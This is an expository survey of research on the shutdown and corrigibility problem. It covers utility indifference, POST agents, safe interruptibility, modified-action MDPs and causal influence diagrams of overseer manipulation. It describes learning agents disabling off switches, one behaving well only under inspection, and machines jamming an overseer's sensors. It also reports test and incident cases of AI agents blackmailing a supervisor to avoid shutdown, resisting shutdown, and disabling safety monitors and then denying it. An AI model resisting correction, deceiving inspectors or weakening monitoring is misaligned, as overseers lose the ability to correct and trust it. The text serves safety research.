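These constructions are complicated because they all pay the agent according to what would have happened without the press. Turner, whose results on POWER counted reward functions, has a small example that explains why a plainer reward won't do. An episode lasts ten steps, and the agent gets a reward only for the state it ends in, which is A, B or C. Unless it disables the correction mechanism on its first move, its overseers replace its policy with one that goes to A. So

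Δ = R(A) − the highest of R(A), R(B) and R(C),

which is never positive. It is zero only if A already has the highest reward, in which case the correction gains the overseers nothing. An agent that accepts corrections toward A, toward B and toward C must value all three equally, and then every policy is optimal and it has no reason to do anything useful.

The reward could also depend on whether a correction took place. If every corrected ending is worth more than every uncorrected one, the agent strictly prefers to accept all three corrections. But if the overseers would normally not correct the agent, and it can manipulate them into doing so, the same ranking makes manipulation optimal. No fixed ranking makes the agent strictly prefer to accept correction in the first setting without also making it seek correction in the second.

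This result concerns only rewards for final states and a correction that doesn't depend on what the agent did beforehand, so it doesn't prove that corrigibility is incompatible with expected-utility maximization. Turner allows that a penalty on the disabling action itself might help, though he regards that as a patch. The correction term f avoids the conflict because the agent recalculates it from the probabilities in its environment, so the ranking of outcomes changes with the circumstances.

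### Thornley's theorems

The philosopher Elliott Thornley (2024) finds a similar conflict in *The shutdown problem* without assuming that the agent maximizes expected utility. The agent can leave a button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one. It has preferences over lotteries, which are probability distributions over trajectories (roughly, possible lives of the agent). Thornley's first theorem is that, under six conditions, an agent that prefers the unpressed outcome reliably chooses to prevent the press, and an agent that prefers the pressed outcome reliably tries to cause it.

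The second theorem concerns how often an agent has such a preference. Imagine an agent that discovers between zero and five facts in a life that is either short or long, and always prefers more facts in a life of the same length. Suppose it is indifferent between a short life with three facts and a long life with two. It prefers a long life with three facts to the long life with two, so it must also prefer it to the short life with three. By the same reasoning, the agent can be indifferent between each short life and at most one long life. There are 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one, and the agent can be indifferent in at most six, so in at least 30 it has a preference about when it shuts down.

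The third theorem covers cases where an agent must give up utility to influence the button. An agent with even a little patience will sometimes accept less utility early on to influence the button later, and the more patient it is, the more it will give up. This is awkward because patience also makes an agent useful.

Thornley argues that a safe design has to break at least one of the conditions. One condition is that the agent has no aversion to tampering with the button in itself. Training such an aversion would break this condition, but he doubts that anybody could verify that the aversion was strong and general enough. Armstrong's indifference breaks another, that the agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available. Thornley's own proposal gives up completeness, the condition that the agent either prefers one of any two options or is exactly indifferent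 between them.

### Preferences only between lives of the same length

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes agents with "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories" (POST). Such an agent has preferences between lives of the same length but none between lives of different lengths, and it chooses randomly when it has no preference. Its preferences are therefore incomplete, as people's often are. Someone might pick at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and also between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, yet always choose mint with chips over plain mint. No assignment of one number to each flavor reproduces this pattern, since pistachio would have to equal both kinds of mint.

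An agent that chose randomly between resisting and allowing shutdown would be useless. But Thornley argues that a competent agent in the real world never faces such a choice, because it always gives some probability to every trajectory length. Its choices are therefore between lotteries that contain the same lengths with different probabilities. Under some further conditions, he proves that a POST agent won't sacrifice anything to shift probability from one length to another.

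For example, an agent that values only paperclips can allow shutdown, making one paperclip if its life is short (probability 0.9) and three if it is long (0.1). It can also resist, but the effort leaves it with one fewer paperclip, so it makes none if its life is short (now 0.1) and two if it is long (now 0.9). The expected totals are 1.2 for allowing and 1.8 for resisting, so an ordinary maximizer resists, with a Δ of −0.6. The POST agent compares 1 with 0 for a short life and 3 with 2 for a long one. Allowing shutdown makes more paperclips in both cases, so the agent allows it.

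This places modest demands on the designer's access to the reward. The agent's preferences between lives of the same length can be badly wrong, as they are here, and it still allows shutdown. Thornley also thinks that a simple condition such as POST is easier to train than full agreement with human wishes. Training it requires an unusual reward, though. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, have an agent play the same small grid repeatedly with no memory of earlier rounds. The grid contains coins and a button that delays shutdown. In round i, a coin of value c earns

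λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m,

where a is how often the agent has already chosen this length of life, k is the number of lengths available, m is the highest total it could collect in a life of this length, and λ is between 0 and 1. With two lengths and λ = 0.9, repeating the first round's length in the second round multiplies the reward by about 0.95, and switching multiplies it by about 1.05. Since the agent can't remember what it chose, its best policy is to randomize evenly and then collect as much as it can.

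Cullen and colleagues trained agents on 976 grids and tested them on 200 held-out ones. Agents trained with the two reinforcement learning algorithms scored 0.75 and 0.77 on neutrality, which measures how evenly an agent randomizes between lengths and has a maximum of 1 for two lengths. They also collected a larger share of the coins available for their chosen length than conventionally trained agents did, by 11% and 18%. A language model that picked from five written options scored 0.96 on neutrality and a perfect 1.0 on collecting coins. These results show that training can produce random choice even in grids the agent hasn't seen. But a perfectly neutral agent in these grids presses the delay button half the time. Thornley argues that agents trained to choose randomly would reliably allow shutdown in an uncertain world. These experiments don't test that step.

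Neutrality makes an agent reckless. Suppose an agent can earn its user $1 honestly or steal $2, and will earn another $100 if it is still running afterwards. Its chance of being shut down before that payment is 1% after honest work and 99% after theft. Honest work is worth $100 on average and theft about $3. The neutral agent steals, because theft earns a dollar more whether or not the agent is shut down before the later payment. Thornley replies that the overseers can shut such an agent down and retrain it to care about not stealing. Hudson objects that values conditional on very unlikely events can dominate the agent's decisions and greatly reduce its performance or even its corrigibility. Thornley's reply works if the first theft does limited damage and the overseers notice it.

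### Paying the agent to defer

All of these proposals try to remove the agent's interest in the button, whereas *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives it a strong interest in deferring. The paper starts from another impossibility result. Nayebi considers environments where shutdown gives 0 reward forever, some catastrophic states give a positive reward, and a tampering action replaces all later rewards with a constant more than twice the normal maximum. No single reward function meets all five requirements across such environments if the agent maximizes its discounted sum. This is not very surprising, since the assumptions make both tampering and catastrophe more rewarding than shutdown.

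Nayebi's agent has five separate scores, in order of priority: deferring to the human, preserving access to the switch, telling the truth, avoiding large side effects, and doing its task. The side-effect score extends attainable utility preservation, which penalizes an agent for changing how well it could pursue other goals. The agent maximizes a weighted sum of the five, with weights far enough apart that the task score can't outweigh the others. If the task score is between −1 and 1, weights of 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1 can meet this requirement. Waiting for the human scores +1 for deference and bypassing her scores −1, a difference of 20 after weighting. Bypassing her could gain at most 12 + 5 + 2 = 19 from truthfulness, side effects and the task, so the agent waits.

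Nayebi proves that this agent meets four of the requirements in a one-step game where neither player sees everything, and extends the result, including the requirement about successors, to longer settings. The weighted sum still combines the five scores into a single number, and the agent defers because the designers reward it for waiting. Having five scores instead of one doesn't by itself make it defer.

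The designers must therefore be able to specify or learn all five scores. For the one-step game, Nayebi bounds the chance that the agent bypasses the human, shuts itself off, lies or causes a penalized side effect by C × (ε_ctrl + 4ε_model). Here ε_ctrl is how far the agent's planning falls short of optimal, and ε_model is the largest error in the learned total for any possible history. C depends on the weight gaps. With the weights above and a smallest side-effect penalty of 0.5, C is 3.2, so if both errors are 0.01, the bound allows a failure probability of up to 16%. Because ε_model is a worst-case error, average accuracy on test data can't establish its size.

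Nayebi shows that a corrigible agent can do harm on balance and an incorrigible one can do good. To prove that the five scores lead to a net benefit, he assumes that the human switches the agent off whenever she expects this to be better, and that being off has an expected value of at least zero at the start.

### Whether the problem is the right one

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad questions the definition that most of this work shares. He replaces the button with a shutdown request and specifies when the agent should honor it. For arguments about existential risk, that is when continuing would lead to an existential catastrophe. He also drops the requirement that the agent not cause its own shutdown, because an agent heading for catastrophe perhaps ought to encourage people to stop it. An agent that resists shutdown partway through a list of math problems can therefore meet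 Thorstad's definition even if it fails Thornley's test.

Thorstad accepts Thornley's proof but disputes what it shows about catastrophes. Thornley's theorem describes what an agent does when nobody has asked it to stop, and a request can change the agent's beliefs about the consequences of carrying on. Thorstad's dog, for example, would rather eat something disgusting than drop it, yet drops it when asked. After such a request, an agent that cares about human wishes will also care whether it complied or tried to prevent the button from being pressed. This violates the theorem's condition that the agent is indifferent to having tampered with the button. The theorem therefore applies to catastrophes only if the agent is badly confused about human wishes or largely unconcerned with them, and Thorstad thinks that this assumption needs a separate argument.

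Thorstad has a good point about using these theorems as evidence of danger, but it is less helpful as advice to designers. Soares and colleagues introduced the button for the case where the agent's goals have come out wrong, and its respect for requests may have gone wrong too. Dropping the requirement about causing shutdown also brings back the agent that misbehaves so that someone will press the button.

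He also argues that proposals such as POST impose a "safety tax". In the coin grids, a neutral agent keeps randomizing between a short and a long life however many more coins the long one offers. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness differs from the total number of coins. The tax is smaller for a deployed agent than for an agent in the grids, since an agent that takes its length of life as given can still invest for the long run. But the deployed agent loses whatever it could have gained by staying in operation, as the theft example shows. Hudson's transformation is meant to avoid this loss, so the objection doesn't apply to every design that removes the incentive to resist.

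## Interruptions that replace the agent's chosen action

Indifference, POST and the corrigibility transformation all change the agent's reward or preferences so that it gains nothing by interfering with the button. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong instead keep the reward function, model interruptions differently, and ask which learning algorithms come to avoid them.

Orseau and Armstrong give the example of a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors or go outside and carry boxes in. Carrying matters more, so it earns more reward. But it rains half the time, and when the robot is out in the rain, a person shuts it down and carries it inside, so it earns nothing for the trip. The lost reward gives the robot more incentive to stay indoors than its designers intended. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the reward function is correct and are concerned only that people's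 interventions will distort what the robot learns about its job. Soares and colleagues, in contrast, wanted a shutdown button in case the reward function was wrong.

### How the override works

An initiation function, I, takes the agent's history and gives the probability that an interruption should start, perhaps because an operator has sent a stop signal or because the robot is on the verge of a cliff. While the interruption lasts, a fixed interruption policy chooses the actions, and might make the robot step back or stand still. A schedule, θ_t, scales the probability of interruption at each time step t by a number between 0 and 1. If the agent's own policy is π, the policy it actually follows is

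θ_t × I × π_INT + (1 − θ_t × I) × π,

where π_INT is the interruption policy. Both I and θ belong to the agent. θ measures how reliably the agent responds once somebody has pressed the button, and not how often people press it. The environment keeps the transition probabilities it would have if there were no overseer.

The schedule is needed because a robot that is always stopped before it reaches a place never learns what is there. Interruptions must therefore sometimes fail, but less and less often as θ rises toward 1. Orseau and Armstrong prove that one sufficient schedule is θ_t = 1 − c/log t, where c is a constant between 0 and 1. With c = 1, the robot would ignore the stop signal about 14% of the time after a thousand steps and 7% after a million, which is a high failure rate for an emergency stop. A smaller c makes the stop signal more reliable but slows exploration. Orseau and Armstrong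 leave open whether θ could rise faster without losing the guarantee.

A learning algorithm is safely interruptible if, despite the interruptions, it learns the policy that would be best if interruptions never happened again. Formally, for any initiation function and any interruption policy, there must be a schedule rising to 1 under which the value of the agent's own policy π approaches that of the best uninterrupted policy. The strong version requires the gap in value to shrink to zero, and the weak version requires only the average gap to do so. The two policies are compared on the history that the interrupted agent actually produced, because early mistakes cannot be undone in some environments.

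A two-state example shows why an agent might fail this test. The discount factor γ is 0.5. In state 1, the agent can take action a, which gives a reward of 1 and leads to state 2, or action b, which gives 0.9 and keeps it in state 1. In state 2, action a again gives 1, but an interruption there forces the agent to take b, which gives 0. Without interruptions, the best policy always takes a and is worth 2. If the interruption takes effect at least half the time, that policy is worth at most 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.75. Always taking b in state 1 is worth 1.8 and avoids interruptions. So Δ, the value of accepting the interruptions minus the value of avoiding them, is at most −0.05. An agent that acted optimally given the interruptions would avoid them, so it would not be safely interruptible.

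### Q-learning and Sarsa

Of two standard algorithms, Q-learning meets the definition and Sarsa does not. Both keep a table with an entry Q(s, a) for every state s and action a, which estimates the total discounted reward from taking a in s. Both usually take the action with the highest entry and occasionally try a random one. After each step, which yields a reward r and a new state s′, they move the entry for the action just taken a little toward r + γ × (the value of s′). Q-learning values s′ by its highest entry, whatever the agent does next, while Sarsa uses the entry for the action the agent actually takes next. Q-learning is therefore "off-policy", meaning it can learn the value of the best policy while following a different one, and Sarsa is "on-policy", meaning it learns the value of the policy it follows.

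If the operator keeps forcing b in state 2, the poor reward lowers the estimated value of b there under both Q-learning and Sarsa. Q-learning still values state 2 by its best action, a, so in state 1 it estimates 2 for a and 1.9 for b, and it keeps choosing a, which leads to the interruptions. Sarsa values state 2 by the actions taken there, half of which are forced b's. Its estimate for a in state 1 falls to 1.75 or less, so it settles on b.

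Orseau and Armstrong prove that, in a finite MDP where the agent can get from any state to any other, and with enough exploration, Q-learning is safely interruptible and Sarsa is not. Their variant, "Safe Sarsa", fixes this by sampling a new next action for the update from the agent's own policy, so the forced action never enters the estimate.

They also dispute the claim that a superintelligent agent would resist shutdown because shutdown lowers its expected reward. Their counterexample is an idealized agent that learns to act well in any computable deterministic environment. It follows the best policy for the first environment, in a list of all of them, that fits its experience, and it sometimes explores at random. With slightly more exploration than in its original design, this agent is safely interruptible in the weak sense. No computer could run it, but it shows that intelligence alone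 doesn't produce resistance. It doesn't resist because it plans as if its chosen actions always go through. An equally capable agent whose plans included the override would find and take the 1.8 in the two-state example.

A safely interruptible agent acts as if it will never be interrupted again, so it has no reason to prepare for a scheduled interruption. If the operator stops the robot every night at 2 a.m., for example, she would like it to finish or secure its work beforehand. Orseau and Armstrong think scheduled interruptions may need a completely different solution.

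### When other agents learn from the interruption

An agent can learn from interruptions that happen to another agent. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) describes two self-driving cars on a narrow road, with Adam in front and Bob behind. Each car gets a reward for arriving quickly and a small penalty for following too closely. Adam often takes over to brake, which slows both cars, but he doesn't dare brake when Bob's car is right behind him, so Bob's car learns to tailgate. Adam can still brake, but he is now afraid to, even when there is snow on the road.

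The definition of safe interruptibility for a single agent refers to the best policy, but with several learners there may be no best policy, since what is best for one depends on what the others do. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore set two weaker conditions. Interruptions must leave the agents able to try everything infinitely often. Given the current tables, the state and the action, the probabilities for an agent's next table update must also not depend on θ.

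Agents meet this definition if they observe everyone's actions, keep an entry for every combination of them, and use an update like Q-learning's. The proof that agents recording only their own actions don't meet it uses a game in which two agents each choose 0 or 1 and earn a reward of 1 if they match. The operator tends to force the first agent to play 0 and the second to play 1, which the second already prefers. When the first agent plays 0, it earns the reward only if its partner is not interrupted, explores, and picks 0. This has a probability of (1 − θ) × ε/2, where θ is the probability that the partner is interrupted and ε is the exploration rate. With ε = 0.2, that is 10% without interruptions and 1% at θ = 0.9. The value the first agent learns for playing 0 therefore depends on how often the operator interrupts its partner, even if both agents use Q-learning.

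The repair is to tell every agent after each step whether any agent was interrupted, and to discard the steps in which one was. Discarding data can mislead the agents. If the designers threw away every step that led to a certain state, the agents would conclude that they could never reach it. El Mhamdi and colleagues avoid this because, in their model, whether an interruption takes effect depends on the state and the actions, not on how the step turns out. An operator who labels a step as interrupted after seeing a bad result would break that condition. The researchers' definition also protects only single updates, so interruptions can still make the agents visit some states more than others. This may lead them to one stable pattern of play rather than another when several are possible.

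### The policy the agent holds and the actions it executes

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, generalize these interruptions with the modified-action MDP. This is an ordinary MDP plus a rule P_A(a | π, s), which gives the probability that an agent with policy π executes action a in state s. They call π the virtual policy and the resulting behavior the empirical policy. Orseau and Armstrong's interruptions are one such rule. The rule can also represent a ban on certain actions, a worn-out motor, or a supervisor who inspects a neural network's internal activity and lets it act only if she is satisfied. Because the rule can depend on the whole policy, it can depend on what the agent would do in other states.

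An agent could respond to such a rule in two ways. It could steer toward states where the rule interferes less, for instance by disabling an off switch or hiding from the overseer. Or it could adjust its policy to avoid triggering the rule, for instance by looking harmless to whoever inspects it. Langlois and Everitt use causal diagrams to work out which learning objectives reward each response.

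In an ordinary MDP, the usual mathematical definitions of a best policy all pick out the same policies. Once the executed action can differ from the chosen one, they come apart:

- Reward maximization looks for the policy that leads to the most reward in the environment as it is, overrides included. Methods that try out whole policies and keep the ones that score well work this way, among them evolution strategies. They account for every intervention, present and future.
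- Bellman optimality, the objective behind Q-learning, values the next state by its best action. The override rule appears nowhere in its equations, so the solution is the best policy for an environment without overrides.
- The virtual policy value uses the next action that the agent's own policy would choose. Langlois and Everitt call the resulting algorithm Virtual Sarsa, and its update is the same as Safe Sarsa's. It also ignores all interventions.
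- The empirical policy value uses the next action that the agent actually executes, as ordinary Sarsa does. This accounts for future interventions, but the agent still picks its current action as if that action were sure to go through.

The empirical objective may have no solution. In one small example, the rule replaces the third of three actions with a bad one, but only if the agent's policy picks the third action with certainty. Under any other policy the third action looks best, so the agent should pick it every time, but once the agent does, it no longer looks best. Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa converge to the optimal values of the MDP without overrides, and that Empirical Sarsa converges whenever a solution exists. The proofs assume that the agent keeps visiting every state-action pair. Occasional random moves normally guarantee this, but they may not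 here because the override can block them too.

A one-step task illustrates the difference between present and future interventions. The agent chooses among three levers worth 1, 0 and −1, and the override favors the levers that the agent's policy makes least likely. Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa put all their probability on the best lever and average −0.46. Empirical Sarsa does no better than the other two because there is no later step at which the override could affect its estimates. Evolution strategies average 0.55 by putting 65% on the worst lever, which makes the override push the agent toward the best one. Langlois and Everitt also tried REINFORCE, an early example of the policy-gradient methods that developers now commonly use to train language models. Unlike any of the other algorithms, it divides its probability almost evenly between the two better levers, and it averages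 −0.54. They left a precise account of its behavior to future work.

### The off switch and the whisky

Leike and colleagues had already seen a difference between algorithms in their off-switch gridworld, though the poor scores across their whole suite make it easy to miss. A2C, which is on-policy, learned to press the button that disables the interruption, while Rainbow, an off-policy descendant of Q-learning, did not. They trained each algorithm for a million steps from 20 random starting points and discarded the worst quarter of the runs.

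Rainbow's result depended on which move it learned from. During an interruption, the environment forces the agent to push up against a wall, whatever move it proposed. Leike and colleagues had to alter Rainbow so that it learned from the forced move. If it had learned from its proposed move instead, it would have learned that moving left through the corridor often gets it stuck, as if the interruption were a property of the corridor.

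Langlois and Everitt repeated the off-switch task with their four algorithms over 15 runs, after changing the grid slightly to make interruptions independent of history. They also ran a small version of the whisky and gold environment from the same suite. There the agent can get some extra reward by drinking whisky on the way to a pot of gold, but afterwards random moves replace 90% of its actions and it struggles to reach the gold.

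| Algorithm | Interventions it accounts for | Off switch | Whisky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | None | Leaves it alone | Drinks |
| Virtual Sarsa | None | Leaves it alone | Drinks |
| Empirical Sarsa | Future only | Disables it | Avoids |
| Evolution strategies | All | Disables it | Avoids |

Virtual Sarsa's chance of disabling the switch rose again late in training. Langlois and Everitt attribute this to instability, since they had to use a fixed learning rate in this task and individual runs switched repeatedly between strategies. So the convergence proof doesn't quite cover the experiment, and the result for Virtual Sarsa is less clear-cut than it appears in the table.

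Ignoring overrides is desirable when they come from a supervisor but harmful when they result from damage to the agent itself. A Q-learning agent drinks the whisky, which makes its moves random, because it learns values as if it could still walk straight to the gold afterwards. The designers can get the right behavior in both cases by treating the two kinds of override differently. If they record the drunken agent's intended moves instead of its random ones, the randomness becomes part of the environment and the agent learns to avoid the whisky. This works only if the override depends only on the state and the agent's action probabilities there, and the designers have to know beforehand which interventions the agent should learn about.

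An algorithm's response to interruptions depends on the quantity it converges to, and in particular on whether the executed action affects that quantity. The 2017 explanation was that off-policy algorithms are indifferent to interruptions and on-policy ones are not. Virtual Sarsa is a counterexample, because it is on-policy but leaves the switch alone. On-policy algorithms also differ from one another, since Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies behave differently when the override affects the current action. The distinction between on-policy and off-policy assumes that an agent has a single policy to learn about. Under an override it has two, the one it holds and the one it executes, and "on-policy" could refer to either.

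In a further task, a supervisor checks how the agent would behave in a simulation and stops it from acting for real if it misbehaves there. Each algorithm's policy was the same in all 100 runs. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa misbehaved openly, and the supervisor stopped them every time. Empirical Sarsa kept to the part of the task that the supervisor doesn't oversee. Evolution strategies earned the most reward, with a policy that behaved well under inspection and badly otherwise. Langlois and Everitt suggest that the algorithms with the lowest reward may be preferable here, because their failures show the supervisor that the reward function is flawed.

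### Why disabling is still worth as much

None of these algorithms changes what the switch is worth. Suppose the goal in the off-switch grid is worth 50, the direct route takes eight steps, and the route via the button takes twelve. The direct route gives 42 if nothing goes wrong and −100 after an interruption, or −29 on average. The button route gives 38, so Δ is −67. Q-learning compares 42 with 38, as though interruptions didn't exist, and takes the direct route. An agent that left the switch alone for this reason would give up 67 points on average, however long it trained.

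This protection depends on modeling the intervention as a replaced action. In the model of the parcel machine, shutdown was a transition to an off state. With a 10% chance of shutdown, Δ was −3.74, and Q-learning on that model would learn to disable the button. Suppose instead that pressing the button leads the overseer to make the machine stand idle on almost every later step. The machine loses nearly the same reward, so Δ is still roughly −3.7, but Q-learning now estimates 10 for sorting and 9 for disabling, and it leaves the button alone. In practice, an overseer who cuts the power, or who lifts the robot and carries it indoors, changes the state of the world as well as the robot's actions, and it takes some care to make the learning data reflect only the change in actions.

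Overseers can also act through the reward, in which case the choice among these algorithms doesn't help. Leike and colleagues include a grid where a supervisor is present half the time, and the agent can see whether she is there. The agent loses 30 points for taking a shortcut when she is present and nothing when she is away. Both Rainbow, which had ignored the interruptions, and A2C learned to take the shortcut when she was away.

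Selecting agents by score can also undo the protection. A developer who trains many Q-learning agents and keeps the one that collected the most reward is running a crude evolution strategy on top of Q-learning. If unstable training led some of the agents to disable the switch, she would keep one of those. Something similar happened in an experiment by William Saunders and colleagues, cited by Langlois and Everitt, in which an agent found inputs that defeated a learned filter for dangerous actions.

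Observations of trained language-model agents are harder to relate to these formal models, because nobody can write down the objective such an agent has learned and compute a Δ from it. Thorstad recounts a test with fictional emails in which Claude 4 blackmailed a supervisor who was planning to shut it down. Thorstad also notes that the resistance in the experiment with the math problems came largely from Grok 4, which still resisted in 67% of runs after a clarified instruction and in 2% after the researchers told it that allowing shutdown took priority over everything else. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed two incidents from its own coding work. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), one agent turned off automatic alerts to the security team, and another removed a monitor and then falsely denied it. Both had considered whether to preserve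 the safeguards and took routine instructions as permission to weaken them. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) identifies the models as GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra and mentions several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off. OpenAI suggested that this could be "benign" over-persistence with a task, but it had no satisfying explanation.

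## The overseer as a variable in a causal diagram

Calculating Δ for the parcel machine required knowing every reward and transition probability. Modellers often lack these numbers but know roughly what affects what. For example, the machine's reports affect what the overseer believes, and her beliefs affect whether she presses the button. A causal influence diagram records only facts of this kind, and sometimes they are enough to show that an agent has no reason to influence the overseer.

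### Nodes, arrows and interventions

A causal influence diagram has chance nodes for facts about the world, decision nodes for the agent's choices, and utility nodes for what the agent maximizes. An arrow into a chance or utility node means that one variable directly affects another. An arrow into a decision node, called an information link, means that the agent knows the variable's value when it chooses. The post *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams* draws a one-step MDP with arrows from the first state and the action to the next state, an arrow from the next state to the reward, and an information link from the first state to the action.

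To calculate anything, the modeller must give each chance and utility node a function that sets the node's value from a random input and the nodes that point to it. The agent supplies the function for the decision node, which is the agent's policy.

An intervention on a node X, written do(X = x), replaces that node's function with the constant x and leaves the other functions unchanged. This is different from observing that X = x. If the machine observes a shutdown request, that is evidence that the overseer saw something wrong. An accidental press of her button by a stranger acts as an intervention, so the request is not evidence about the machine's condition, but the variables that depend on the request still respond to it.

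### Control and response

An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable X if it can gain utility by influencing X. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) defines this formally. The incentive exists if every optimal policy meets the following condition. In some situation that can arise, the agent's expected utility would be different if X took the value it would have had under some other decision d, while the actual decision's effects by other routes stayed the same. *Incentives from a causal perspective* (Everitt, Fox and colleagues) describes the same idea as giving the agent two copies of its decision, one of which affects the world only through X.

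The graphical test for an incentive to control X is whether a path of arrows runs from the decision through X to the utility. An earlier definition counted anything the agent would like to control, so a chess program had an incentive to control whether its opponent resigned immediately, even if it could not influence this. The newer test excludes such cases because it requires a path from the decision to X.

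A response incentive exists on X if every optimal policy makes the agent's decision change under some intervention on X. To pass the test for this incentive, a diagram must have a path from X to something the agent observes and another from the decision to the utility. The observation must also provide information about the utility beyond what the decision and the agent's other observations provide. *Agent Incentives* (2021) proves that both tests are sound and complete. If a diagram fails a test, no choice of functions can produce the incentive, and if it passes, at least one choice does.

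For an overseer, designers would usually like a response incentive on her instructions without an instrumental control incentive on them.

### A machine that can change its overseer's mind

Suppose a machine has a fault half the time and cannot detect it. Its first action can affect what the overseer believes about its condition. She then gives an instruction, the machine takes a second action in reply, and it either shuts down or keeps running. The arrows are:

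first action → belief → instruction → second action → shutdown → reward

Two more arrows run from the fault, one to her belief and one to the reward.

The tests cover a single decision, so we assume for now that the machine always obeys and treat its second action as a chance node. The path from its first action to the reward passes through the overseer's belief, her instruction and the shutdown, so the machine may have an instrumental control incentive on each of them. It has none on the fault, because its action cannot affect it.

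The diagram doesn't show how the machine would influence the overseer's belief. In this example, she judges its condition correctly 80% of the time. The machine can show her its logs, after which she always judges correctly, or jam her sensors, after which she never asks it to stop. It earns 10 for running without a fault and 0 for being off. The table compares two rewards for running with a fault.

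| First action | Running with a fault earns −20 | Running with a fault earns 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 2.0 | 4.8 |
| Show the logs | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Jam the sensors | −5.0 | 9.0 |

Showing the logs leaves her influence in place, so Δ is 5 − (−5) = +10 for the first reward and 5 − 9 = −4 for the second. If running with a fault earns x, Δ is −x/2, which changes sign when running with a fault is worth as much to the machine as being off. The arrows are the same in every case, so the diagram shows that her belief is worth influencing, but not whether the machine gains by informing her or by blinding her, or how much it gains. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that graphical analysis of responses gives only a yes or no, and leave measuring the degree of an agent's influence to future work.

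If the first action is fixed and the second is the decision, the diagram allows a response incentive, because the overseer's instruction gives the machine information about the fault, and the fault affects the reward. If designers delete the arrow from the fault to the reward, the instruction no longer gives the machine information about its reward, and an optimal machine can ignore her. With the arrow in place, the test shows only that an optimal machine may have to respond to her instruction in some way, which could include doing the opposite of what she asks.

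### Deleting an arrow

Deleting any arrow on the path from the first action to the reward removes the machine's reason to influence the overseer's belief, but the other consequences depend a good deal on which one is deleted.

- **First action → belief.** The overseer could rely on a camera that the machine cannot reach. This is the most direct remedy but the hardest to guarantee, since a capable machine may find other ways to reach her.
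- **Instruction → second action.** A machine that never reads her instructions has no reason to influence them. This also removes her control, unless she can pull the plug. If she can, an arrow runs from her instruction straight to shutdown and the incentive returns.
- **Shutdown → reward.** Designers could pay the machine a forecast, made beforehand, of what it would have earned. It would then have no reason to resist shutdown, but no reason to carry it out either.

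Carey and colleagues apply the last kind of change to a social media system that chooses posts to maximize clicks. The posts change users' opinions, which affect their clicks, so the system may gain by making people easier to predict. They propose rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions. This deletes the arrow from the changed opinion to the reward, although the posts still change opinions.

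They add that an agent's lack of incentive to influence an overseer's belief means little if another variable acts as a proxy for that belief. For example, the agent might have a reason to keep her inbox quiet, and she could still miss a warning.

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, find a further problem. Developers commonly fit a user model to past clicks. If people reacted to posts differently, the fitted model would differ too, and so would the reward and the policy trained on it. The system would then be adapting to how its posts change people, although the diagram shows no path through their changed opinions. Kenton and colleagues conclude that graphical analysis is reliable only if the functions at the other nodes don't adjust to one another. An approval model retrained on an overseer's past decisions could break this condition in the same way.

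### Definitions of a controllable agent

Carey and Everitt use these diagrams to define good shutdown behavior without reference to the agent's objective. In their shutdown problem, a path runs from the agent's first decision through the human's request, the agent's second decision and the shutdown to the human's utility, where zero marks a neutral outcome. Shutdown and the decision to obey have separate nodes because an agent that has built disobedient subagents may be unable to shut everything down.

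An agent is obedient if it is certain to shut down under the intervention do(request = shut down). Because this is an intervention, the condition covers even requests that the human would never make. Weak obedience covers only the requests she does make.

The human is vigilant if she requests shutdown whenever the agent would leave her worse off on average by continuing than by stopping, given what she can observe. She can be vigilant and still request shutdown when she doesn't need to. The average depends on what the agent will actually do, so she isn't vigilant if she fails to request shutdown because the agent has fooled her into expecting good results.

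An agent is cautious if shutting it down would on average leave the human no worse off than the neutral level. Without this condition, an agent could make itself indispensable. Suppose it reroutes a city's power through itself, so that people lose 50 if it continues and 100 if it is shut down. A vigilant overseer would let it continue, and people would lose 50 even though the agent would have obeyed a request to stop.

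A shutdown instructable agent is obedient, keeps the human vigilant and is cautious. Carey and Everitt prove that such an agent benefits the human, meaning that her expected utility is at least zero. Whenever continuing would be worse for her than stopping, she asks the agent to stop and it does. She therefore does at least as well as she would if the agent always shut down, and caution guarantees that her expected utility in that case is at least zero.

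The conditions on the human and on the harm from shutdown are both necessary. In a proof by Nayebi, acting always causes the human a loss of 2, switching off causes a loss of 1, and the human always tells the agent to carry on. An agent that waits for her, tells her the truth and obeys her causes a loss of 2. A vigilant human would have reduced the loss only to 1, because shutdown is also harmful.

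### Doing what she wants without being told

Constant supervision is often impractical, so Carey and Everitt also define shutdown alignment. A shutdown-aligned agent stops whenever continuing would be worse for the human, given what she observes, even if she doesn't ask it to. If the agent is also cautious, it benefits her too.

One example is a chatbot trained to maximize the time people spend with it. Suppose half its users gain 1 from a conversation, the other half lose 1, and ending it is worth 0. A chatbot that doesn't manipulate anyone and stops when asked produces an average benefit of 1/2 per user. Another chatbot manipulates every user into asking for the opposite of what they want, then does the opposite of what they ask. It stops for the same users and produces the same average benefit, so it is shutdown aligned, but it is neither obedient nor respectful of users' judgment.

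The difference appears when people change their minds. Turner had suggested non-obstruction as the underlying reason to want corrigible systems. In Carey and Everitt's version, a policy is non-obstructive over a set of possible changes in the human's values and behavior if, after each change, the agent still leaves her at least as well off as shutdown would. If the chatbot's users come to care only about having their instructions followed, the inverting chatbot gives them −1, while shutdown would give them 0.

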